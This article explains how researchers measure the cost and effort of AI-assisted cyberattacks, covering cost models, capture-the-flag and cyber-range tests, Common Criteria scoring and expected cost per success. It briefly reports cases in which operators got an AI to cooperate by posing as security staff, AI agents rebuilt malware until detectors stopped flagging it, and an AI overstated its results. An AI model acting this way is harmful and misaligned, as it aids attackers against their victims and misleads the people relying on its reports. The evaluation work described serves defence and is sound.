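# Measuring the cost and effort of AI-assisted cyberattacks

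## What an attacker has to pay for

The cost of a cyberattack is everything an attacker must spend to break into a computer system and gain something by it: working hours, money, computing power and skill. Security researchers estimated such costs before language models could run commands, reasoning that a rational attacker won't attempt an attack that costs more than it brings in. AI developers, government institutes and security firms now measure these costs for attacks in which an AI system does some or nearly all of the work. Some stages of an attack have always been slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill, which kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) described the main danger of advanced AI in this field as the chance that it will greatly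 reduce the cost of those stages.

### The stages of an intrusion

Defenders have long described an intrusion as a chain of steps, because an attacker who fails at one step usually fails altogether. The defence company Lockheed Martin published the best-known version, the cyber kill chain. It has seven steps, from "reconnaissance" to "actions on objectives". MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, groups those methods under 14 headings. In plain terms, the attacker finds a target, finds a flaw, gains entry, moves through the network, reaches the goal and profits from the result.

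A ransomware attack goes through the whole sequence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models a crew of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources. The crew attacks companies of 75 to 250 employees and hopes for an average ransom of about $100,000. It looks for companies whose internet-facing software has a known but unpatched flaw, and uses that flaw to get onto one machine. From there it spreads to others, collecting passwords and permissions until it controls systems the company cannot do without. It copies the files, encrypts the originals, and demands money for the decryption key and for a promise not to publish the copies. Someone must then negotiate the ransom and launder the payment. Crew members may specialise, and the larger criminal group that supplies the ransomware often handles the negotiation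 and laundering. In the baseline model only about 30% of victims pay, so a technically successful attack often earns nothing.

The stages draw on different resources:

| Stage | Labour and skill | Clock time | Computing and infrastructure | Exposure to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Patient research, little of it specialised | No deadline | Scanning machines, purchased data | Low, though active scanning leaves traces |
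| Finding a flaw | The rarest skill, if the flaw is new | A race against the repair, if the flaw is known | Copies of the target's software or hardware for study | None while the work stays on the attacker's own machines |
| Gaining entry | Adapting a known method to this victim | Short, unless a person has to open a message first | Servers, web domains, email accounts | First contact with the victim's defences |
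| Moving through the network | Judgement in unfamiliar surroundings | Hours to months | Control servers, stolen passwords | High, since any login or scan may raise an alarm |
| Reaching the goal | Often routine once the attacker has administrator rights | Depends on the volume of data | Storage and bandwidth | Total, if the attacker encrypts the victim's files |
| Profiting | Negotiation, fraud, money laundering | Depends on the victim | Payment channels, websites for leaked data | To the police more than to the victim |

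The most expensive stage of an attack depends on the target. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* (Haga, Meland and Sindre, 2020) examines an attack on the electronic chart that a ship's crew steers by. To study the chart system, the attacker could buy a unit for $10,000 to $30,000 or run a much cheaper software simulation. Delivery accounted for much of the expense because the system had no network connection, so somebody had to get onto the bridge or bribe an insider.

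The cost of exposure is harder to estimate than anything else in the table, because the attacker incurs it only when caught. Haga and colleagues noted that a cheaper set of resources may produce a less stealthy attack, so a low estimate can describe an attack that defenders would quickly stop. Being caught also creates work, since spies who write their own tools have traditionally had to write new ones each time defenders learned to recognise the old ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that gave this work to AI agents, which rebuilt any program that a security product flagged until the product no longer flagged it.

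### Fixed and marginal costs

An attacker pays some of these expenses once and others for every target. Suppose a tool costs $60,000 to build and $500 to use against each company. Attacking one company then costs $60,500, but the average falls to $1,100 per company for a hundred companies and $560 for a thousand. In general, the average cost per target is F/n + m, where F is the fixed cost, n is the number of targets and m is the marginal cost of each one. The average therefore depends mostly on F for an attacker with one target and mostly on m for an attacker with many.

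AI can lower either term. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and only 54 had used it to move through a victim's network. Most of the recorded help therefore went into preparation, which is largely a fixed cost, although use shifted toward work inside live networks in the second half of the year. The sample includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, and attackers who avoided detection may have used the models differently.

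Attackers can also avoid some fixed costs by reusing others' work. Finding a previously unknown flaw can take an expert months, but once the software's maker publishes a fix, criminals compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. British government agencies quoted by Murray and colleagues say a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) usually circulates on criminal forums within a week of the fix. Attack software spreads in a similar way. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a system for running intrusions with Claude. Anthropic found that by September 2026 anyone could download public frameworks that reproduced much of it.

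The dollar figure in an evaluation is usually a marginal cost. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, points out in *When Success Rates Mislead* that this figure can be too high or too low. An attacker who has invested in good tools may pay less per attempt than the evaluators did, and one who cannot reproduce their set-up will pay more.

### Agents, scaffolds and tokens

An agent is a language model that works toward a goal by running commands and using tools over many steps. The model only produces text. Software called the scaffold gives it the goal, runs the commands it writes, returns their output and prompts it for the next step. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes this loop as observing, planning and acting. The attacking agent in that study began with only one computer of its own and the network address of an entry point. It had no map of the target and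 no passwords for it.

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. They charge for both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. The model keeps no memory between steps, so an agent's scaffold resends the record of the attempt each time, and later steps cost more than early ones. Providers reduce this cost by discounting text they have just processed, and scaffolds reduce it by summarising the record when it grows too long. In the tests reported in *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), this happened when the record filled 90% of what the model could read at once.

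Evaluators usually set a token budget, the most tokens an agent may use in one attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cyber tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, the equivalent of tens of millions of words. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

An attacker may not pay an AI provider for using its model. Someone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, on private machines pays for hardware and electricity instead. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that no provider can see this activity. Other attackers steal access. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September 2026 cases used a victim's stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack further organisations.

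People still have work to do when an AI agent runs the attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese group divided the work in an operation that targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. The operators built the scaffold, chose the targets and persuaded Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of legitimate security firms. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work, and Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results, but Anthropic didn't say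 how long this took.

### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

Evaluators cannot test agents on real companies, so they measure costs in artificial settings. The simplest is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a self-contained hacking exercise. The organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, which the agent must find by exploiting a weakness in a program or website. An attempt succeeds when the agent submits the right string. Cybench, a widely used collection, has 39 such challenges from four competitions, covering codes and ciphers, web attacks, the analysis of unfamiliar programs and other skills. Kassianik and colleagues gave each agent a command line, the programming language Python and three guesses at the flag. They ran every challenge three times and stopped any attempt that reached its spending cap, which was $2.10 for most models.

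A CTF challenge leaves out much of what an intrusion costs, because it points the agent to the target and usually has no defenders. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Irregular found that when agents had to find the vulnerable target within a wide domain themselves, they did worse and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

Cyber ranges restore some of the missing work. A range is a simulated network on which an agent can try a whole multi-step attack, taking one machine and using it to reach the next. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) allows 500 rounds of action in its test of what an agent does after the first break-in. A machine counts only if the agent reached it through services that the network exposes or from a machine it had already taken. The results are for pairs of scaffold and model, such as OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, because the test measures the scaffold as well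 as the model. On a range without defenders, being detected has no consequences, so a noisy method looks as good as a quiet one. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* adds defending agents.

As models have improved, evaluators have moved from multiple-choice quizzes to capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and then to realistic attacks, as Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that the industry was already redesigning its measurements.

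### Time, compute and expertise

All the models in Irregular's web challenges solved the same nine of ten, so the number solved could not rank them. Models with nearly equal scores can still differ in cost. In July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% of Cybench for $94.58. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, would have reached 76.1% for $30.43 if the researchers had stopped each attempt at 80 cents. These sums cover the models' tokens but not servers or human reviewers' time.

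The resources needed to solve the same task can differ between models by far more than threefold. One model might cost $1 and another $1,000, or one might need only a beginner to operate it while the other needs an expert to correct its mistakes. A table of solved tasks would record the same result for both. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, describes one remedy, which is to fix a score and find the fewest resources needed to reach it. This gives a number only for models that can reach the score. Another remedy is to calculate the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. Both measures require a decision about which resources to count, and the three that matter are time, compute and expertise.

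Compute is a poor measure of how long an attack takes. Twenty copies of an agent working side by side use as many tokens as twenty runs in a row but finish in a twentieth of the time, which can decide whether an attacker gets in before a company repairs its software. Elapsed time also differs from human working time, since an attack that lasts hours may take only minutes of human work. Expertise can't be converted into hours, because a beginner given ten times as long as an expert may still never find the flaw.

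Money can buy some of each, since criminals sell tools and hire out their skills. Researchers sometimes convert everything into dollars. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, converted experts' estimates of working days at a salary of $500,000 a year. This is reasonable for a state agency that can hire at such rates, but close to meaningless for a lone beginner, who has neither the salary to offer nor the knowledge to tell a competent accomplice from a fraud. Haga and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to infer likely attackers by matching the total cost of an attack to an attacker's wealth. This proved of little use, so their software checks money, time, technical skill, access and willingness to break the law separately, and rules out any type of attacker who falls short on any one of them.

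## Scoring attacker effort by points, time and money

Haga and colleagues kept an attacker's resources separate because they learned little from the total. Laboratories that certify security products, by contrast, add these resources up. They test smartcards, network equipment and other products under the Common Criteria, an international standard, and must decide how capable an attacker each product can resist. The current version of the evaluation method is Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), which replaced version 3.1 for most new evaluations after June 2024, according to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024).

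### Points for an attack

An evaluator who finds a way to break a product rates the attack on five factors and adds the points. A total of 0 to 9 means an attacker of "Basic" potential could carry it out. The next bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). A product whose maker claims it resists High attackers fails if an attack worth 21 points breaks it.

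One of the method's worked examples is an attack on a terminal that asks for a numeric code. If the user picks a four-digit code, the rules allow 5,026 possibilities, so an attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses in quick succession, but an attacker who stays under that limit can make 60 guesses an hour and gets in after about 42 hours. The attack scores one point because a layman can do it within days using ordinary equipment.

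A harder attack shows what an AI agent does to the score. Suppose that someone wants to break into the controller of an office's electronic door locks by finding an unknown flaw in its software and writing a program to exploit it. Anyone can download the software, and the attacker needs two units for testing and a few hours' access to the target. An expert working alone takes ten weeks and writes extensive testing programs, which count as specialised equipment. A novice hands the job to a commercial agent, which finishes in nine days. The attack and its durations are invented, but the points are those of the current method:

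| Factor | Points available | Expert alone | Novice with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | From 0 for a day or less to 19 for more than six months; up to two weeks earns 2, and between two and three months earns 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 1 |
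| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 21 (High) | 3 (Basic) |

With a score of 21, the controller could keep a certificate for resisting Moderate attackers. With a score of 3, it would fail at every level, even though its software is the same. The lower score counts because the method tells evaluators to consider the combination that requires less effort when one resource can replace another.

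Adding points also fixes an exchange rate between resources. The table gives 6 points for an expert's skill, 4 for taking a month and 7 for taking two. An attack that takes an expert a day therefore scores about the same as one that takes a layman six or seven weeks. Common Criteria acknowledges that these values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

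Smartcard evaluators already use a different table, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published in *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025). GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body, shows it beside the general table in its slides *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026). The smartcard table has separate points for identifying an attack and for exploiting it, which comes close to separating fixed from marginal cost. The general table has one figure for elapsed time, so an attack that took six months to develop and then works on any unit in a minute gets the same time points as one that takes six months on every unit. The slides use the word "catastrophic" for attacks that scale, as the first of these does.

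### Effort as a random quantity

A points score describes one known attack, but it doesn't give the probability that a system will survive the next attacker. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) set out to define that probability. They started from reliability engineering, which describes a machine by its chance of running for a given time without failing. Time is a poor measure of security, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues replaced it with the attacker's effort, which was meant to cover money, elapsed time, experience and ability. One of their examples is a bribe, which takes no time to offer but is more or less likely to succeed depending on its size.

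Let E be the effort needed for the next breach. Nobody knows it in advance, so it is a random quantity, and the security function is

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system survives an attack of effort e. The mean effort to the next breach is the area under this curve. In the simplest case every extra unit of effort has the same small chance of success, whatever the attacker has already tried. Then R(e) = exp(−λe), where λ is the rate of breaches per unit of effort, and the mean is 1/λ. A system with a mean of 100 hours would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 hours of attack and a 14% chance of surviving 200.

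Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the rate is constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so success should become less likely over time, but they also learn about the system, which should make success more likely. The two effects might cancel out. Some systems might also withstand any amount of effort. If there is even a small chance of that, R(e) never falls to zero and the mean effort is infinite, even if most attacks would succeed within a day.

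The constant rate also implies that, if attackers are independent of one another, a thousand of them who spend an hour each are as dangerous as one who spends a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues asked whether independence was a reasonable assumption, since attackers may all draw on the same small stock of ideas. Copies of one AI model seem especially likely to do so, in which case a thousand short attempts would achieve less than the formula predicts.

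Estimating R(e) requires records of many breaches, with the effort behind each one measured on a common scale. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a first attempt to collect such records, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The researchers let final-year computer engineering students attack a network of 22 workstations that other people were using for their normal work. The students had ordinary user accounts and reported on their own activity. The researchers planted no flaws for them to find. Because they did not know how to include expertise in a measure of effort, the researchers chose attackers of similar ability.

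Based on later experiments, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) divided an attacker's work into learning, standard attack and innovative attack phases in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*. They expected few breaches in the first and last phases. A companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributed any success in the learning phase mostly to luck. In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would if breaches occurred at a constant rate.

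This supports the simplest model, but the evidence comes from students of similar skill and covers only the middle of the process. The result is also measured in time, while *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* lists education, skill, working hours and processor time as parts of effort. The finding doesn't show how to combine them. Even the hours can be ambiguous. Researchers who later used the Chalmers data could not tell whether an average of about four hours per breach, for a team of two, meant four hours of work in total or eight.

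### Time and market prices

Those researchers were McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*. They worked at Idaho National Laboratory and wanted to know how much a set of repairs had improved an industrial control system. Their time to compromise is the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of privilege on one component. Its expected value is

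T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁).

P₁ is the probability that the attacker already has a working exploit for one of the component's known flaws, in which case the break-in takes t₁, set at one day. Otherwise the attacker tries to find or write an exploit, at 5.8 days per flaw tried, for an expected total of t₂. u is the probability that this fails for every known flaw, in which case the attacker must discover a new flaw or wait for someone else to publish one, which takes t₃.

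The weakest component of the control system had 19 known flaws. An expert has about a 60% chance of already holding a suitable exploit, which gives a time of 1 day, and can otherwise always write one, which gives 5.8 days. The expected time is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or about 2.9 days. McQueen and colleagues reported 55.5 days for a novice. The repairs left 11 flaws on that component, which raised the expert's time only to 3.8 days and the novice's to 79.1. With no known flaws, the estimates were 21.0 and 193.4 days.

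To use the model, a defender has to count the known flaws and make assumptions about the attacker. McQueen and colleagues assumed that a novice had 50 ready exploits, the number on one public website, and postulated 450 for an expert. One specialist looked at 20 flaws and judged that a novice could exploit 15% of them and an expert all of them. The model also assumes that exploits are spread evenly over all known flaws. McQueen and colleagues admitted that this is incorrect, because attackers are more likely to have exploits for widely used software.

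An AI agent would affect more of the model than its skill settings. If it let a novice exploit every flaw, the estimate for a component without known flaws would fall from 193.4 days to the expert's 21.0. But the 21-day estimate depends on how quickly people found flaws and wrote exploits around 2004, and agents can speed up both. The model also uses time to measure effort, which works only if the attacker works at a steady rate, and someone using agents can run one copy today and fifty tomorrow. Later papers changed the mathematics but still used time as the unit. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* divides a system into zones and models the attacker's path through them, and *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* corrects shortcomings in the original model.

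Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, measured attacker effort in money, at prices set by buyers and sellers. He defined a system's cost to break as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability". If a company offers $5,000 for a working exploit against a rival's product and somebody sells it one, a criminal could have bought the same exploit for that price, so the product's cost to break is at most $5,000. To find a lower limit, the company can offer $20,000 for every flaw in its own product and repair each one reported. When nobody will supply another flaw at that price, the cost to break is at least $20,000.

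Measuring effort by an exploit's price avoids the problem that stopped the Chalmers researchers. The price includes the seller's skill, and the buyer doesn't need to know whether the exploit came from an expert, a lucky student or an agent. Researchers only have to observe a sale or an unclaimed reward.

The lower limit is the less reliable one. It assumes that everyone who could find a flaw hears of the reward and prefers it to other offers, so it would miss a flaw that a spy agency keeps for its own use. It also becomes outdated if a cheaper model brings the cost of finding a flaw below $20,000, and the company learns this only when someone claims the reward or breaks in.

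A system's cost to break covers finding and exploiting a flaw, but not moving through a network or laundering a ransom. A defender also can't simply compare this cost with the value of what the system protects. Schechter suggested that a system costing $1,000 to break might be strong enough to protect $100, but not if the attacker can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

### Messages, tokens and cost

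The records that Littlewood and colleagues lacked are easy to get from an AI agent, because its scaffold logs every message and counts the tokens. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, built an effort score from such logs. A language model first reads the log of an attack and turns it into an attack graph, a diagram of what the agent found and how one finding led to another. Each step toward the next vulnerable point then gets a score between 0 and 1:

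S = w₁(1 − (m − 1)/(M − 1)) + w₂(1 − t/N) + w₃(1 − c/C).

Here m, t and c are the messages, tokens and dollars that the step used, and M, N and C are the totals for the whole log. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1.

For example, suppose a log has 101 messages, a million tokens and a bill of $5, and the weights for messages, tokens and money are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A step that used 11 messages, 200,000 tokens and $1 scores 0.27 + 0.32 + 0.24 = 0.83, while a step that used 61 messages, 700,000 tokens and $3.50 scores 0.33. The more laborious step has the lower score, so the formula measures ease. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that higher values mean greater effort, but their own comparison with an earlier method is consistent with the formula, because 0 stands for a point the attacker cannot reach.

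The score can rank the steps of one attack but cannot compare two attacks, because it divides each step's figures by the totals of a single log. If the same 200,000-token step came from a log of ten million tokens, its token term would rise from 0.8 to 0.98, even though the agent had done the same work. The cost term adds little information because the researchers estimate a step's cost in proportion to its tokens. They acknowledge this overlap and suggest adjusting the weights. The formula also leaves out human work.

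Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues use the scores to calculate which paths an attacker should prefer and which points a defender should watch, then give the agent a summary of the results. In 44 runs against one practice target, the summary raised the agent's success rate from 20.0% to 42.9%. This is evidence that the summary helped, but the runs didn't test whether the score matches the effort an attacker would need.

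### When skill comes by the token

The points table has the opposite gap, because it covers human skill but has no entry for tokens. In the door controller example, the novice's total of 3 depends on treating the agent as standard equipment, which Common Criteria defines as equipment the attacker can readily obtain. A commercial agent fits that definition. An attacker who has to build an extensive scaffold could be using specialised equipment, which would raise the total to 7. An evaluator might instead argue that the attack still needs an expert and that the agent is the expert. The total would then be 9 with standard equipment and 13 with specialised equipment, and 13 is enough to move the attack into the next band.

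The method already accounts for the fact that free tools can let unskilled people carry out skilled attacks. But an agent, unlike a downloaded tool, costs money to run. A nine-day attack that uses $20 of tokens gets the same score as one that uses $20,000, unless the evaluator classes the larger expense as bespoke equipment, a category that can include very expensive items.

Failed attempts add to the bill but may leave the score unchanged. The basic table does not account for attacks that depend on luck, although evaluators may adjust a rating to allow for it. Suppose the novice's agent succeeds in only one of ten nine-day runs. Doing the ten runs one after another takes about three months, which earns 10 points for time and a total of 11. Doing them all at once results in the same token bill but takes only nine days, so the total stays at 3. Trials with human participants could measure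 how often a novice with an agent actually succeeds.

The table's points for knowledge and access remain more reliable, because buying tokens doesn't get an attacker a badge to a locked building or a design document that only a few people have seen. An attack that needs both critical knowledge and difficult access scores 11 + 10 = 21, which is High even for a layman who needs only a day. Ratings fall for products that depend on a shortage of experts. The points for knowledge are less reliable than those for access, because if an agent can work out a secret design from the software a company ships, the attacker no longer needs the document.

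## Expected cost per success, and why a success rate alone misleads

A Common Criteria score may leave out the cost of failed attempts. Expected cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, includes it. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs an average of 1/p attempts for one success, so the expected cost is

c × 1/p = c/p.

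*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defined expected cost per success for language models in general and applied it to arithmetic, mathematics and knowledge questions. Its formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it gives an infinite cost for a model that can never succeed. Irregular proposed the same measure for cyber evaluations, which usually report only the share of attempts that succeed.

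A success rate alone can make a dangerous ability look weak. If a model breaks into a system in 1% of its attempts and each attempt costs $1, an attacker can expect to get in for $100 on average. The same rate can also describe very different threats. At a 5% success rate, the expected cost per success is $2 if an attempt costs ten cents and $2,000 if it costs $100. And if a new model is a hundred times cheaper to run but no better at the attack, the expected cost of a success can fall from $100,000 to $1,000 with no change in the success rate.

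A model may have a skill but succeed only occasionally, and someone who can afford to keep trying will eventually benefit from it. Irregular suggests that people misread low success rates because they think of exams, where a student who keeps failing probably doesn't know the subject.

### Paying for failures

Irregular reported results for two challenges from its tests of a leading model. One involved the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme. The other required the agent to move through a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

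| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The model solved the network challenge more than twice as often as the cryptography challenge, but each success cost over four times as much. Ranking the two by success rate would make the cryptography challenge look harder, even though an attacker on a small budget could more easily afford a success there. Irregular allowed 100 rounds of action on the cryptography challenge and 1,000 on the network challenge, which explains part of the difference. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how such limits affect cost per success, which first falls and then rises as evaluators allow more work per attempt.

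Successful runs cost less than average because the agent stops when it finds the flag, while a failing agent often continues until it reaches the limit. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives a similar pair of figures for CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws in real software. Trials cost $1.53 on average, while successful ones cost $0.81.

The cost of a successful run is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker pays. If a successful run costs s and a failed run costs f, the expected cost per success is

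s + f(1 − p)/p.

In the network challenge, the expected cost of $965 per success covers one successful run at $7.15 and about 23 failed runs at roughly $42 each. Failed runs account for more than 99% of the total. An attacker who could recognise and stop hopeless runs early would save most of that money, even if the model succeeded no more often.

### What a typical attacker would spend

Most attackers who tried the cryptography challenge would pay less than the average of $224, because a few unlucky ones would pay far more. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

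1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1.7%, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 41st attempt, so the median attacker spends about $156 to succeed. Reaching a 95% chance takes 175 attempts and about $667. An attacker with $224 can pay for 58 attempts and has a 63% chance of success. The ransomware crew in Murray and colleagues' model has $1 million in resources, so all these sums are trivial for it, although solving one challenge corresponds to only a small part of such a crew's work.

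The calculation assumes that each new attempt has an independent chance of success. Whether that holds depends on why the agent fails. In one of the web challenges that Irregular built with the security company Wiz, the agents had to find a folder that a website had left open to the internet. They guessed folder names from lists they wrote themselves, and they failed when the right name wasn't on the list. Each run produced a new list, so trying again helped. In another challenge, someone had left the site's login details in public code repositories, but none of the agents looked there in any run. A hundred more runs might well have failed in the same way, though a hint from a person might have been enough for an agent to succeed.

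Repeated attempts can also all fail because they start from the same poor information. Irregular and Wiz used an agent to investigate a real break-in and gave it three web directories from an initial search. It took about 500 actions over roughly an hour, all within those directories, and found nothing. A human investigator ran a wider search and found the way in after about five minutes. If the researchers had run twenty copies of the agent with the same three directories, all twenty might have searched the wrong place.

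Even when attempts are independent, evaluators can estimate a low success probability only roughly. The simplest result that would give Irregular's 4.16% success rate is one success in 24 runs. If that was the result, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 a run, the expected cost per success could then be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000. One more success would have halved the cost estimate. A figure such as $965 is therefore misleadingly precise unless the evaluator also publishes the number of runs and successes.

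### When no attempt succeeds

If a model never solves a challenge, dividing by the number of successes gives no answer. The money spent on failures still provides a lower limit. Suppose an agent fails n times in a row. If its success probability is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% whenever p is larger than about 3/n. An evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that p is less than 3/n. If the runs cost the same and the total bill is S, each run costs S/n, so the expected cost per success is more than

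(S/n) ÷ (3/n) = S/3.

The approximation works well for about 30 runs or more, and the exact limit is a little higher for fewer runs. Irregular contrasts a challenge that remains unsolved after $10,000 in tokens with one that the evaluators abandoned after $2. If the $10,000 paid for many equal runs, a success probably costs more than $3,300, whereas the $2 is almost no evidence of what a success costs. To show that a success costs more than $100,000, an evaluator has to spend about $300,000 on failed runs.

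Irregular treats a complete lack of success as a likely limit of a model's ability, and any success as a reason to ask what the attack would cost. But whether a model succeeds at all in a test often depends on luck. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 37% chance of failing all of its first 100 attempts. Evaluators would then record no ability, although an attacker paying $1 per attempt would spend $100 on average to succeed.

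A common way of calculating confidence intervals can make the problem worse. OpenAI calculates them by repeatedly drawing samples from a model's attempts. It warned in its GPT-5.2 report that this can give intervals that are too narrow when a model has made few attempts and succeeds close to 0% of the time. If the model has had no successes, every sample also contains none, so the interval has zero width. The S/3 rule avoids treating the success rate as if it were known exactly.

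The lower limit also applies only to the agent and setup the evaluators tested. A better scaffold, longer runs or a human hint could reduce the cost to a few dollars. Irregular therefore asks evaluators to report what they spent before giving up, including on tools and human help.

Similar arithmetic applies when a model fails a group of different challenges. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from Irregular, asks agents to break into current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the nine challenges it attempted in the hardest category, "Elite". If those nine are a fair sample, the result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with the model being able to solve up to about 28% of such challenges.

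### Averages over different targets

Combining targets that an agent can break with targets that it can't gives an average that may be wrong for both groups. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent against ten companies' systems at $2 per attempt, and the agent always breaks into five of them and never into the other five. The overall success rate is 50%, so the expected cost per success is $4. But five of the systems cost $2 to break, and this agent can't break the other five at any price. Treating 50% as the chance of success on every attempt would also give a 94% chance of breaking into a given company within four attempts. For a company chosen at random, the true chance is 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

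Some flaws in CyberGym were much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reproduce than others. With a limit of $2 per flaw, it scored 28.9%. If its chance of success had been 28.9% for every flaw, 30 attempts at each would have reproduced practically all of them. When Anthropic removed the limit and allowed 30 attempts, the model reproduced 66.7% and failed all 30 attempts on the rest. Thirty attempts at one flaw cost about $45, according to Anthropic, which noted that real attackers are rarely restricted to $2.

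Erol and colleagues avoid part of this problem by calculating the cost for each question separately before averaging. Evaluators of cyberattacks can do the same and publish the full list of costs, with a lower limit for each challenge the model never solved.

The combined figure is still useful for an attacker who doesn't care which companies they break into. A criminal who tries each of the ten companies once pays an average of $4 per break-in. Someone who wants to break into one particular company needs the figure for that company, and may find after many failed attempts that no amount of money would have been enough.

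### Costs in system cards

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Most system cards have given success rates for cyber tests without costs. When Irregular proposed its cost-per-success measure, it named the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as exceptions. Anthropic gave the cost of a CyberGym trial, but only OpenAI published Irregular's measure. GPT-5.2 averaged $10.80 per success for finding and exploiting flaws, $3.70 for simulated network attacks and $12.90 for avoiding detection, assuming GPT-5's token prices.

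Those averages cover only the challenges GPT-5.2 solved, and leaving out unsolved challenges can make a better model look worse. Suppose a model solves three challenges at $5 each. Its successor solves the same three at $4 each and also solves a fourth, at $100. The average cost per solved challenge rises from $5 to $28, even though the successor is the better model.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published a comparison instead of dollar amounts. Irregular found that GPT-5.5's cost per success was lower than GPT-5.4's, by a factor of 2.7 on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attacks with several stages. The average success rate on that benchmark rose from 9% to 26%, a factor of 2.9. Most of the saving therefore probably came from fewer failed runs per success, with little change in the cost of each run.

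The July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 Sol gives Irregular's success rates but not the cost per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives no amounts either, but reports that a success cost about the same as with GPT-5.5, or slightly more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the next major model's successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. That comparison leaves out failed runs, which made up nearly all the cost in the network challenge. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded more often, averaging 59% on CyScenarioBench against GPT-5.6 Sol's 27%, so its cost per success was probably lower too, unless its failed runs were much more expensive.

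Some published results don't let readers calculate the cost per success. On its own cyber ranges, OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if GPT-5.5 completed it at least once in 16 attempts. Under this rule, a model that completes a scenario 20% of the time has a 97% chance of passing. Its results would look nearly identical to those of a model that never fails, although the less reliable model needs an average of five runs per success.

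### When a failure ends the attack

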